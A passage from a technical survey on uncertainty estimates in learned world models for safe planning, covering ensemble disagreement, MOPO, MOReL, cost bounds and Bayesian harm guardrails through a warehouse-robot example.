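| Variation in the likelihoods the models give one outcome | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one model from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The standard deviation and variance of the whole ensemble did best. Both combine disagreement with the predicted variances. The largest predicted variance, which the offline method MOPO subtracts from the reward, came fairly close. It did so even though the simulated robots had no randomness for it to capture, because a network learns to predict a large variance wherever its forecasts tend to miss, whatever the reason. In a real warehouse, the same estimate would also be high in a busy, unpredictable aisle that the model knows well.

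For HalfCheetah, the best correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.61 when a policy was exploiting the model, which is when an agent most needs the estimate. Lu and colleagues also tested whether the estimates could pick out the worst 10% of predictions. When one of these was paired with one of the other predictions, the ensemble's standard deviation was higher for the worse prediction about 90% of the time. The figure was 79% when the test was to pick out the 10% of cases farthest from the training data. The models in an ensemble can therefore agree on cases far from their training data, and in these tests their predictions were often accurate when they did. No single number of models was best for every robot and dataset.

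### Errors that every model shares

Disagreement can only reveal errors on which the models differ. For squared error this is exact. If the true outcome is $y$, then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\hat f_m - y)^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\hat f_m - \mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{(\mu - y)^2}_{\text{shared error}}.$$

Suppose the rack in the example falls over, so the true tilt is 90 degrees. The average squared error of the five models is then 7,070.8. Disagreement between the models accounts for 14.8 of that, or about 0.2%, and the remaining 7,056 is shared error. The robot can calculate the disagreement before it acts, but it can calculate the shared error only after the rack has fallen.

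Models with the same data and design can share an error for many reasons. If none of the records contains a fall, no member of the ensemble has learned what one looks like. If networks revert to the average of their training data, as Kang and colleagues found they often do, all the members revert to nearly the same average. The members don't always agree, however, as Ni and colleagues' slot-machine example shows.

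Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simple artificial curve. The left side was hard to learn but had almost no noise, and the right side was easy to learn but noisy. All ten networks in an ensemble smoothed over the hard part. They were all wrong there but disagreed little, and their predicted variance was too high, so the ensemble's error was counted as noise in the data.

They also trained models on 20 freshly drawn datasets, with ten random starts for each. The forecasts varied more across these models than within the original ensemble, because the members of an ensemble all learn from the same sample. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) is more favorable to ensembles. It finds that randomness in training appears to account for most of the epistemic uncertainty it measures, so an ensemble would miss only the smaller part. But it measures only how much trained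 models vary, which doesn't capture mistakes they all make. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating any such estimate as a lower bound on the true uncertainty.

Making the models larger may help somewhat. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, divide a language model's avoidable error into a part that combining several models removes and a part that remains. Both parts shrink as models grow, but the second shrinks faster, so disagreement between models reflects a growing share of the total. In one family of models, a tenfold increase in size would reduce the first part by about 37% and the second by about 48%. They also found that models that share more of their training before branching off differ less from one another. An ensemble made with little compute, by copying a nearly finished model and briefly training each copy, will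 therefore look more certain than one whose members train separately from the start. They studied text prediction, so the sizes of these effects may differ for robots.

### When the floor becomes slippery

Disagreement should also rise when a familiar action meets unfamiliar physics. Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested this in *Nothing to Disagree About*, using the block-pushing task Push-T and a world model that predicts compressed images. They trained three versions of the model's prediction network and measured true error as the distance between the block's predicted and actual positions. Each ratio compares runs that include the change to otherwise identical runs without it.

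| Change | True error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor, on which the block keeps sliding | 2.79 times | 0.77 times |
| Much higher friction between the pusher and the block | 1.45 times | 1.07 times |
| Sudden shove, when it happens | 11.2 times | 1.00 times |
| Actions unlike those in the training data, after ten imagined steps | 2.6 times | 1.2 times |

On the slippery floor, the error almost tripled while disagreement fell by about a quarter. A change in lighting, which has no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any change in friction did. For unfamiliar actions, disagreement did change in the same direction as the error, but by much less.

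Khan and Šiljak attribute the failure on the slippery floor to the networks not using the block's motion. Each network received three consecutive frames, which together showed how the block was moving, but removing all signs of motion from them barely changed the accuracy. In training, the block moved only while the agent was pushing it, so the latest frame and the action were nearly enough to predict its next position. All three networks therefore learned to predict without the evidence of sliding. Khan and Šiljak expect that a more varied ensemble wouldn't help if its members also didn't use this evidence, though they haven't tested one. Their networks had only about 5% as much training as the published model, but that model didn't use the block's motion either.

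Disagreement was more useful for ordinary situations. Its rank correlation with the true error was 0.56 one step ahead, but only 0.22 after 15 imagined steps. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found another problem in long rollouts of Dreamer, a widely used type of world model. When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement started high and soon fell to normal levels, while the predicted body positions drifted further from the true ones. The imagined states were moving back toward familiar ones, where the model's members agreed, even though the simulated robot would not have gone there. The model also overestimated rewards. A warehouse model that drifted toward familiar states in this way might predict that a leaning rack would settle back upright, and its disagreement might fall with every step.

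In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) compared familiar and random actions using five world models of a simulated running robot. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with prediction error for actions like those of a trained policy, but 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, for random actions.

Adding a measure of distance from the data improved the ranking slightly for these five models. When Vakalis applied the same combination, unchanged, to two other types of model, it did slightly worse than disagreement alone on both (0.756 against 0.776, and 0.388 against 0.417). Distance alone did much worse, at 0.521 and 0.140. Disagreement is therefore a reasonable default, but a method's good result on one model is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

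### Penalizing disagreement in a navigation task

These studies compared disagreement with prediction error. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested whether an agent that avoids disagreement also avoids accidents. A simulated robot had to cross a 10-by-10-meter arena, past eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. A collision ended the episode. The robot sensed its surroundings with lidar, which measures distances with laser beams.

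The world models learned from 200 recorded episodes, or about 57,000 steps. At each step, the planner imagined 50 sequences of ten actions and chose the sequence $\tau$ with the lowest cost:

$$C(\tau) = d_{\text{goal}}(\tau) + 0.01 \sum_t \|a_t\|^2 + \lambda \, \mathcal{R}(\tau).$$

Here $d_{\text{goal}}$ is the remaining distance to the goal, the middle term discourages large movements, $\mathcal{R}$ is an estimate of risk, and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. Wang kept the model and the planner fixed and tried four versions of $\mathcal{R}$:

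- Disagreement about the imagined states, for which Wang used an ensemble of three networks.
- The output of a collision predictor, a small network trained on about 50,000 recorded steps with labels for whether a collision came next.
- Time to collision, which is how soon the imagined path comes within 0.4 meters of an obstacle.
- The smallest distance between the imagined path and any obstacle the lidar has detected, assuming that the obstacles stay where they are.

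| Risk estimate | Collisions with no penalty | Collisions at $\lambda = 1$ | Collisions at $\lambda = 5$ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 26% | 30% | 34% | 0.60 |
| Collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% | 0.97 |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% | Not reported |
| Smallest lidar distance | 26% | 4% | 1% | 1.00 |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well an estimate separates collisions from safe states. It is the probability that the estimate is higher for a randomly chosen collision state than for a randomly chosen safe state. Random guessing would score 0.50 and a perfect estimate 1.00. At 0.60, disagreement ranks the collision higher in 60 out of 100 pairs.

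Collisions went up even though an AUC of 0.60 is better than chance. Wang's explanation is that the models disagreed mostly in open areas with few records. Once the lidar had detected a moving obstacle, its path was fairly easy to predict, so the models agreed. The correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. The penalty therefore steered the robot toward predictable paths, some of which ran through narrow gaps next to moving obstacles. The AUC is an average over all the states the robot visited, so it doesn't directly measure how well disagreement separates the few paths the planner has to choose between from one place.

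Each collision rate comes from 200 episodes and has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Wang's significance test for disagreement compares its 34% collision rate with the predictor's 14%, but doesn't test the rise from 26% to 34%, so chance may explain part of that rise. The results are stronger evidence that disagreement failed to prevent collisions than that it caused more.

The collision predictor reduced collisions by a little under half, although the paper calls this "an order of magnitude". Its AUC of 0.97 is hard to explain, because the paper lists only the robot's own position, heading, speeds and action as inputs, and the obstacles are in new places in every episode. The lidar result is easier to explain, because a collision in this simulator means that the distance to an obstacle is close to zero.

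A more accurate world model did little to make the robot safer. With no risk penalty, increasing one model's training data from 25 to 400 episodes cut its prediction error by a factor of 3.4, but the collision rate only fell from 16% to 14%.

The study tested only a small ensemble in one kind of arena, where the robot could not observe everything that mattered. Wang expects penalties on disagreement to work better where the agent can observe the whole state and costs change smoothly. The better signals also required someone to know about the harm in advance. The predictor needed recorded collisions, and the lidar was useful because the designer knew that collisions were the danger. If the shortcut instead crossed a floor panel that couldn't bear the robot's weight, and no panel had ever broken, the predictor would have no examples to learn from and the lidar would show a clear path.

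### Model error and harm are different things

An estimate can track the model's error without tracking harm. If the rack has fallen on each of 50 recorded trips, the models will all predict that it will fall again, so disagreement is low even though harm is almost certain. In an empty aisle with an unfamiliar floor, the models may disagree about where the robot will stop, although there is nothing for it to damage.

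Wang's planner had no separate term for predicted collisions, so it did not penalize a path for a crash that all the models predicted. An impact penalty normally includes the predicted harm, so the error estimate is needed only for harm that the model fails to predict. Wang did not test an error estimate together with a penalty for predicted harm, so the 34% figure doesn't show how well the two would perform together.

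This suggests two tests for any error estimate:

1. Is it higher where the model's forecast of the side effect is less accurate?
2. Among actions that the model forecasts to be safe, is it higher for those that turn out to cause harm?

An estimate that passes only the first test may track errors that don't matter, such as those in the robot's stopping position. An estimate that passes only the second may be useful for known harms, as the lidar distance was, but it doesn't measure how reliable the model is.

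Both tests should use the side effect itself, not the average error over the whole state. In another experiment, Vakalis started a simulated robot from the same state with different actions and compared the real effects with the predicted ones. Three versions of one model predicted the overall change in the compressed image well, but their predictions of how the action would affect the robot's speed were worse than assuming it had no effect. The designer can instead measure how much the models disagree about the side effect, for instance by comparing their predictions of the rack's greatest tilt.

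### Withholding whole kinds of action

Developers often test a model by withholding a random 10% of the records. About 360 of the robot's 400 nearly identical drives on the long route would then stay in the training data, so the test would show how the estimate performs on familiar actions. Vakalis's results for familiar and random actions show how misleading such a test can be.

A better test makes some recorded actions untried again, by removing every record of them before training. For the warehouse, this could work as follows:

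1. Sort the records into kinds of action, such as reversing, towing a cart or brushing against a shelf. Keep near-duplicates together. If a new aisle is what makes the shortcut untried, sort by aisle as well.
2. Choose several kinds to withhold, including some that caused the side effect or nearly did. Keep a few for a final check, and do not look at them while developing the method.
3. Remove one kind completely and train every member of the ensemble again from scratch. If the method uses an error predictor or a learned distance, retrain that too.
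4. For each withheld record, start the models from the recorded state and forecast the side effect of the recorded action. Save the forecast and the error estimate before looking at the outcome.
5. Compare the forecast with the outcome, and also with the simple prediction that the action has no effect. If the model does worse than that, its forecasts for this kind of action have no value.
6. For the first test, calculate the rank correlation between the error estimate and the true error. Compare only forecasts that look equally far ahead. When Khan and Šiljak mixed short and long rollouts, simply counting the steps ranked the errors as well as disagreement did, because both grow over time.
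7. For the second test, take the actions that the model forecast to be safe and calculate the AUC for whether harm followed. Wang suggests rejecting any signal that scores below 0.65, which would have ruled out disagreement in the navigation task. Also list each harmful action that got a low error estimate, since a good average can hide them.
8. Put the records back, remove the next kind and repeat. Report the result for each kind separately, and give the worst one as much attention as the average.

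The number of kinds of action withheld matters more than the number of records. A thousand records of reversing still provide only one test of how the estimate performs on a new kind of action. If the estimate gives adequate warning for each of eight withheld kinds, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate for new kinds is $1 - 0.05^{1/8}$, or about 31%. This bound assumes that the next kind is drawn at random from the same collection as the withheld ones, but the shortcut may be more unusual than any of them.

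The second test also requires some recorded harm. If no rack has ever fallen, the robot's developers can use records from another warehouse, push an empty rack over under controlled conditions, or simulate falls and withhold those. They can't label a harm that nobody has thought of, so in that case they can only run the first test on the effects they do measure.

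## Adding uncertainty to the impact penalty

An error estimate affects the robot's behavior only if it is part of the score that the robot maximizes. The simplest way to include it is to subtract it from the score, so that a plan with an unreliable forecast needs a higher predicted reward to be chosen over a plan with a reliable one. In offline reinforcement learning, researchers have proved that this penalty gives a guarantee if the error estimate is never too low. The same proof works for harms, with the signs reversed.

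### How one-step errors add up

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) proves the guarantee by considering rollouts that switch from the model to the real world partway through. Let $W_j$ be the expected total reward when the model determines the first $j$ transitions and the real world determines the rest. $W_0$ is the true return, and as $j$ grows, $W_j$ approaches the return the model predicts. $W_j$ and $W_{j+1}$ differ only in whether the model or the real world determines transition $j+1$, so the total error in the predicted return is a sum of one-step errors.

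Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each of three steps as long as it keeps moving. It has a 10% chance of getting stuck after each step, but the model predicts that it never does.

| Transitions determined by the model | Expected reward | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$ | |
| The first | $1 + 1 + 0.9 = 2.90$ | $0.1 \cdot 1.9 = 0.19$ |
| Both | $1 + 1 + 1 = 3$ | $0.1 \cdot 1 = 0.10$ |

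Each increase is the model's error at that transition multiplied by the future reward that depends on it. An early error produces a larger increase because more reward comes after it.

In general, let $J(\pi)$ be the true return of a policy and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ the return that the model predicts. Then

$$\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \, G(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

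where $G(s,a)$ is how much the model overrates the value of the next state. The robot can't calculate $G$, which depends on the true values, but it can bound it. If the reward per step lies between 0 and $r_{\max}$, no state is worth more than $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. $G$ is therefore at most that amount times the total variation distance between the model's next-state probabilities and the true ones. If an estimate $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as this distance everywhere, then

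$$J(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda u(s_t,a_t)\big)\right], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma \, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The robot can calculate the right-hand side without moving, because the average is over rollouts in the model. In the three-step example, $u$ is 0.1 and no later state is worth more than 2. Subtracting $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$ for each of the two transitions gives $3 - 0.4 = 2.6$, which is below the true value of 2.71.

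The policy with the best penalized score also has a true return of at least $J(\pi) - 2\lambda\epsilon(\pi)$ for any alternative $\pi$, where $\epsilon(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of $u$ along the alternative's rollouts. The factor of 2 is there because the model may underrate the alternative by up to $\lambda\epsilon(\pi)$, and the penalty then subtracts another $\lambda\epsilon(\pi)$. Since $u$ is small along the long route, the bound guarantees that the robot will do almost as well as it would by taking that route. The bound is loose for the shortcut, so the robot may pass it up even if it is excellent.

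The theoretical weight $\lambda$ is severe. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a maximum reward of 1 per step, it is 19, so an error of just over 5% cancels the largest possible reward for that step. The guarantee fails wherever all the models in an ensemble share an error, because $u$ is then too small.

### What the penalty achieved in 2020

In practice, Yu and colleagues used the largest standard deviation predicted by any of five networks as $u$ and chose the weight separately. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. They tested the method on 12 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded behavior by simulated robots, in which a score of 0 corresponds to random behavior and 100 to an expert. MOPO averaged 36.7, compared with 23.5 for MBPO, the method it builds on, which has no uncertainty penalty. MOPO scored higher than MBPO on 11 of the 12, and on 6 it had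 the best score of all the methods compared.

Two other tasks required behavior that the recorded policies had not been trained for. One used recordings of a two-legged robot learning to run, but rewarded jumping while running. The other used recordings of a four-legged robot learning to run straight ahead, but rewarded running at a 30-degree angle.

| Method | Jumping | Running at 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|
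| Best recorded episode | 1,809 | 2,312 |
| MOPO without the penalty | −981 | 19 |
| Penalty on ensemble disagreement | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| MOPO's usual penalty | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Penalty on the model's true error | 3,819 | Not available |

Without the penalty, the jumping scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5,625. Penalizing the true error did no better than penalizing the rough estimate of it, so a more accurate estimate would not have helped in this test.

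The penalty worked less well at larger angles. When Yu and colleagues changed the angle to 45 degrees, the agent scored 81% of what the best recorded episode did. At 60 degrees it only matched the average recorded episode, and at 90 degrees its score was negative. The recordings included everything the robots had done during a million steps of learning, so they were far more varied than 400 nearly identical drives. The scores are evidence that a penalty on uncertainty can make a learned model usable somewhat beyond its data, but they don't show whether it prevents side effects, because they measured reward in simulations where the robots had nothing to damage.

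### The same bound for costs

To limit harm, a planner needs an upper bound on the true cost instead of a lower bound on the true reward. Ma and colleagues, whose count-based error bound requires so many trials, derive one by the same argument. If the cost $c$ of a step is between 0 and $c_{\max}$, then

$$J_c(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda_c u(s_t,a_t)\big)\right], \qquad \lambda_c = \frac{\gamma \, c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

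The uncertainty term is now added. A planner that keeps the right-hand side below a limit also keeps the true expected cost below that limit. Ma and colleagues extend this guarantee to every policy the agent tries during training by dividing the permitted chance of failure among the training episodes.

Their practical method, Conservative and Adaptive Penalty, adds $\kappa u$ to the predicted cost and adjusts the weight $\kappa$ after each episode, raising it if the real cost was over the limit and lowering it if it was under. They first tested the method in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, with 30 rounds of training in each. With no penalty, an average of 10.2 policies per world exceeded the cost limit during training. A fixed weight of 0.1 reduced this to 0.7 but lowered the final reward from 0.50 to 0.45. With the adjustable weight, no policy exceeded the limit and the reward was 0.49.

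The next tests used neural networks. A running robot had to keep its speed cost below 152, and a car that learned from images was never supposed to skid.

| Weight on uncertainty | Runner's reward | Runner's cost | Runner's episodes over the limit, of 100 | Car's reward | Car's episodes with a skid, of about 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 | 26.9 | 184 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 | 35.4 | 149 |
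| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 30 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 52 |
| Adjusted | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 93 |

The adjustable weight gave a good compromise for the runner, while a weight of 10 kept it safe by preventing it from learning to run. The car still skidded in nearly half its episodes. A limit of zero allows no violations, but the method adjusts the weight in response to violations that have already happened. That is acceptable when a violation means a few seconds of excess speed, but not in a warehouse, where the first violation could be a fallen rack.

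An upper bound on expected cost also permits rare disasters, as *Towards Safe World Models* points out. For example, a limit of 1 allows a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm with a cost of 1,000. A designer who considers that chance too high has to assign the harm a larger cost or set a separate limit on its probability.

### An impact penalty has two errors

The cost in these experiments depended on one course of events, whereas an impact penalty compares two. When the penalty counts delayed effects, as Krakovna and colleagues propose, the model has to roll out both, and either rollout can be wrong.

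If the predicted values $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ and $\hat{Q}(s,\varnothing)$ for one auxiliary task are wrong by at most $e_a$ and $e_\varnothing$, Turner and colleagues' bound on the penalty's error gives

$$\big|Q(s,a) - Q(s,\varnothing)\big| \le \big|\hat{Q}(s,a) - \hat{Q}(s,\varnothing)\big| + e_a + e_\varnothing.$$

Suppose the model predicts a value of 9 after the shortcut, with an error of up to 4, and a value of 10 after waiting, with an error of up to 1. The predicted impact is 1, but the true impact could be as high as 6, if the shortcut leaves a value of 5 and waiting leaves 11. Adding only the shortcut's error to the predicted impact gives 5, which is too low. Leaving out the baseline's error matters most when the baseline is hard to predict.

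The bounds on rollouts can supply $e_a$ and $e_\varnothing$. They hold for a fixed policy, though, whereas the AUP penalty assumes the agent pursues each auxiliary task as well as possible. One remedy is to fix a policy for each task in advance and use it in both rollouts.

Adding the errors is sometimes too cautious, because an error shared by both values cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. An ensemble can use this by calculating the difference within each model and then comparing the differences. Suppose three models predict values of 7, 9 and 11 for the shortcut and 8, 10 and 12 for waiting. Their predictions differ for both values, but each gives an impact of 1. This agreement is useful evidence, but it does not provide an upper bound, because all three models could be wrong about the difference in the same way.

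### Five models and two routes

An ensemble therefore produces several predicted differences, and the designer has to turn them into one penalty. In this example, taking the shortcut earns a reward of 75. Five models predict that it will change what the robot can achieve later by +20, −20, +5, −5 and 0, compared with waiting. The long route earns 60, and all five models agree that its impact is 2. With a penalty weight of 1, the long route scores 58, and the shortcut's score depends on the rule:

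| Rule | Penalty for the shortcut | Its score | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the average prediction | 0 | 75 | Shortcut |
| Average of the five penalties | 10 | 65 | Shortcut |
| Average prediction plus one standard deviation | 13 | 62 | Shortcut |
| Average prediction plus two standard deviations | 26 | 49 | Long route |
| Penalty from the worst model | 20 | 55 | Long route |
| Hard stop if two models differ by more than 10 | Excluded | None | Long route |

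The average prediction is zero because the increases and decreases cancel out. Four of the five models predict a change, yet the shortcut gets no penalty at all. Raising the penalty weight doesn't help either, since it only lowers the score of the long route. With the average of the penalties, the robot switches to the long route once the weight exceeds about 1.9, and with the worst model it does so at about 0.83. For any set of $M$ predicted differences $d_m$,

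$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_m d_m\right| \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_m |d_m| \le \max_m |d_m|,$$

so the three rules always come in this order of caution. In code, the difference between the first two is only whether the program takes the absolute value before or after averaging.

The average penalty is a sensible forecast if the five models are equally likely to be right and the robot will face many unrelated shortcuts. But if the robot takes the same shortcut every day, the differences between the models won't average out, because a loose rack will be loose on every trip.

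Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, contrasts two ways of handling this. A robust method chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across a set of plausible models, regardless of how likely each model is. A risk-sensitive method takes likelihood into account and may accept a small chance of a bad outcome. Rigter warns that the robust approach can perform worse in nearly every case to protect against a very unlikely one. A single badly trained network could make the robot avoid a harmless shortcut forever. One compromise is to average the penalties from only the worst few models. Here the three largest penalties are 20, 20 and 5, which average 15, so the shortcut would score 60 and narrowly win.

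The worst of five trained networks is also not the worst plausible model, because five networks are a tiny sample of the models that fit the data. Rigter's method, RAMBO, searches more widely by training the model itself to predict pessimistic results for actions outside the data. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as plausible if its predictions stay within a certain margin of the average model's. Wendl and colleagues can't search all of these models, so they prove that the highest expected cost among them is at most the average model's expected cost with a multiple of the uncertainty added at each step. Adding uncertainty to the cost can therefore replace the search for the worst plausible model. Their agent switches to a known cautious policy whenever this upper bound would exceed the cost budget. The proof requires that the true dynamics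 lie within the margin and that a safe policy already exists.

### The wrong sign, and the wrong forecast

MOPO subtracts uncertainty from the reward, which makes an agent more cautious. Subtracting it from the impact measure would do the opposite, making the shortcut more attractive the more the models disagreed. In the example, the average penalty is 10 and the standard deviation of the predictions is about 13, so the impact would be about −3 and the score about 78, which is more than the shortcut's reward.

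*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that deliberately chooses exploratory actions using a low estimate of their cost, so that it visits uncertain places and learns about them. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) searches a single set of plausible models for the best and worst results, which gives both an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate. The optimistic estimate is useful for deciding what to investigate in a simulator, but a decision about a real rack should use the pessimistic one.

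None of the rules helps if all five models wrongly predict a change of 0. The average, the standard deviation and the largest penalty are then all zero, the hard stop is not triggered because the models agree, and the shortcut scores 75 under every rule. Information about the risk must come from outside the ensemble, for example from a sixth model that an engineer adds by hand. Such a model has its full effect only if the rule gives weight to the worst case. Suppose it predicts that the rack falls, a change of −50. The worst-model rule then gives the shortcut a score of 25, and the robot takes the long route. Under the average-penalty rule, the penalty is only 8.3, so the shortcut still wins with 66.7.

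The reward of 75 is also a forecast. If it could be 10 too high, a cautious planner should use 65 and then subtract the upper bound on impact. The shortcut would then score lower than the long route even with only one standard deviation added to the average predicted impact.

### Stopping where the model is unreliable

A large enough reward can outweigh a gradual penalty for uncertainty. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cut-off instead. It divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the model's error there, measured as a total variation distance, is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$. Whenever a rollout reaches an unknown pair, it moves to an artificial state called HALT, where it stays and collects a large negative reward at every further step.

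HALT exists only in the planner's model. If the robot takes the shortcut anyway, nothing stops it from driving into the rack. Its purpose is to make plans that pass through unknown territory score so badly that the planner avoids them. In the theory, every step in HALT gets the worst possible reward, so no real future from that point could be worse.

The result is again a lower bound, with a margin for the errors that remain. Apart from errors about the starting state, the pessimistic model overrates a policy by at most

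$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward. With $\gamma = 0.95$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and a permitted error of 1%, this is 7.6, while total returns can only range from −20 to 20. Even small errors in the known region add up over a long plan.

No such guarantee is available for a neural network, so the practical version trains four models and calls a combination unknown if any two of them differ by more than a threshold. For the shortcut, the largest difference is 40, between +20 and −20. A threshold of 10 rules the shortcut out. With a threshold of 50, it counts as known and its uncertainty has no effect, whereas a gradual penalty would still include that uncertainty. MOPO can also accept a few uncertain steps to reach familiar states, while MOReL forbids any step on which the models differ by more than the threshold.

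On the 12 D4RL datasets, MOReL averaged 64.4, compared with 36.6 for MOPO. The two methods differed in more than the form of the penalty, including how they trained their policies, so the gap in scores doesn't prove that a hard stop is better. In another set of tests, planning without pessimism often worked well at first but got worse as training continued, which suggests that the planner was exploiting errors in the model. With the hard stop, the model's predicted return never rose far above the true return.

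MOReL's performance also depended heavily on the recorded behavior. The simulated four-legged robot reached a return of 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy, but only 1,001 with the same amount of data from random movement. Kidambi and colleagues prove that if the data lack what the best policy would do, every offline method will, in the worst case, fall short of that policy.

### The most cautious plausible theory

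An ensemble contains whatever models training produced. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, instead consider explicit theories of the world, each with a probability. They assume that one theory is right, without knowing which. A majority vote among the theories fails if the right one is in the minority, but the highest estimate of harm from any theory is at least as high as the right theory's estimate.

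Listening to every theory, however far-fetched, would block nearly everything, so Bengio and colleagues keep only the plausible ones. The procedure is:

1. Start with a prior probability for each theory and update it on the data, which gives the theory's posterior probability.
2. Sort the theories from most to least probable.
3. Keep a theory if its probability is at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it.
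4. Take the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory assigns to the action, and reject the action if this exceeds a cut-off.

Suppose there are three theories about the rack beside the shortcut:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance that the rack falls if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| The rack is bolted down | 90% | 0% |
| The rack is loose | 8% | 30% |
| The rack is badly damaged | 2% | 90% |

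The average chance of a fall is $0.08 \cdot 0.3 + 0.02 \cdot 0.9$, or 4.2%. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound is 30%, because it excludes the damaged rack, whose probability is only 2%. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the bound includes the damaged rack and is 90%.

The bound holds at all times with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory. If the rack is damaged and that theory has a prior of 2%, $\alpha$ must be below 0.001 for 95% confidence. If the true theory has a prior of zero, no choice of $\alpha$ gives this guarantee. The five-model failure recurs here, because a fall that no theory describes can't raise the bound.

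Drives on the long route can't show which of these theories is right, so the bound for the shortcut correctly stays high until someone inspects the rack.

Bengio and colleagues have a second, simpler bound, which is the probability of harm under a single theory. They choose the theory with the highest product of its own probability and its probability of harm. In the rack example, this is the loose-rack theory, at $0.08 \cdot 0.3 = 0.024$, against 0.018 for the damaged-rack theory. The bound is therefore 30%, which is too low if the rack is in fact damaged. The proof assumes independent data from a fixed source, and theories that make different predictions about those data. The three rack theories don't meet the last condition, and theories about an untried action often won't.

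They tested both bounds in a game with ten actions. The agent had to infer a hidden pattern of ten zeros and ones, which determined the average reward of each action. If any reward exceeded a threshold, the game exploded and the episode ended, so pursuing high rewards was also dangerous. Each episode lasted up to 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting. They compared the cautious bounds with a guardrail that used the average probability of harm and another that used the true probability.

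The cautious guardrail rejected almost every action when $\alpha$ was small, so explosions and rewards were both rare. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like the guardrail that used the average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. The simpler bound was about as restrictive as the cautious guardrail with a small $\alpha$. In this game, using the worst plausible theory therefore had no clear advantage over averaging, even though the true theory was always among the 1,024 candidates.

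The test also showed why limiting the risk of each action isn't enough. Even the guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per action. If every action carried that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or about 93%.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among the open problems. There may always be some simple theory that fits all the data but predicts harm from a harmless action. It is also unclear how to calculate the probabilities of realistic theories, or how to find the most cautious plausible one quickly enough to check each action. They suggest training neural networks to do both, but a network's errors could then make the bound too low.

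### What a penalty on uncertainty does by itself

Sometimes the designer has no measure of impact, and an uncertainty penalty is the only protection in the system. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested what such pessimism does on its own by training agents on recordings of simulated robots in which the true rewards had been replaced with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true values.

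In one dataset, a one-legged robot hopped forward for an average of 457 steps before it fell. An agent that copied the recorded actions lasted 541 steps. ATAC, a pessimistic offline method, lasted almost the full 1,000 steps with zero, random or negated rewards, even though the negated rewards penalized it for moving forward and staying upright.

This happened because the recordings ended when the robot fell. A pessimistic method treats whatever follows the end of a recording as bad, so the agent tries to stay within the recorded states for as long as possible, which for the hopping robot means staying upright. Li and colleagues prove that agents trained with sufficiently pessimistic methods act as if they were explicitly forbidden to leave the data. Their proof covers MOPO and MOReL, but their experiments used methods without a world model.

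If the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within those states, then with high probability the resulting agent visits only safe states. This could be useful where nobody can write down what counts as harm, because careful human operators may have avoided the harm anyway. The 400 drives on the long route are such data, and a robot that stays close to them will not knock over the rack beside the shortcut.

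The condition about the data is essential. In the experiments with false rewards, Li and colleagues removed the final transitions in which the robot fell. Otherwise, the agent could have stayed within its data by falling over and lying on the ground. More varied data also weakened the effect, because they gave the agent more ways to stay within them, including bad ones. The two-legged runner's recordings were all the same length, however well it ran, and with false rewards the agents mostly did no better than the recorded behavior.

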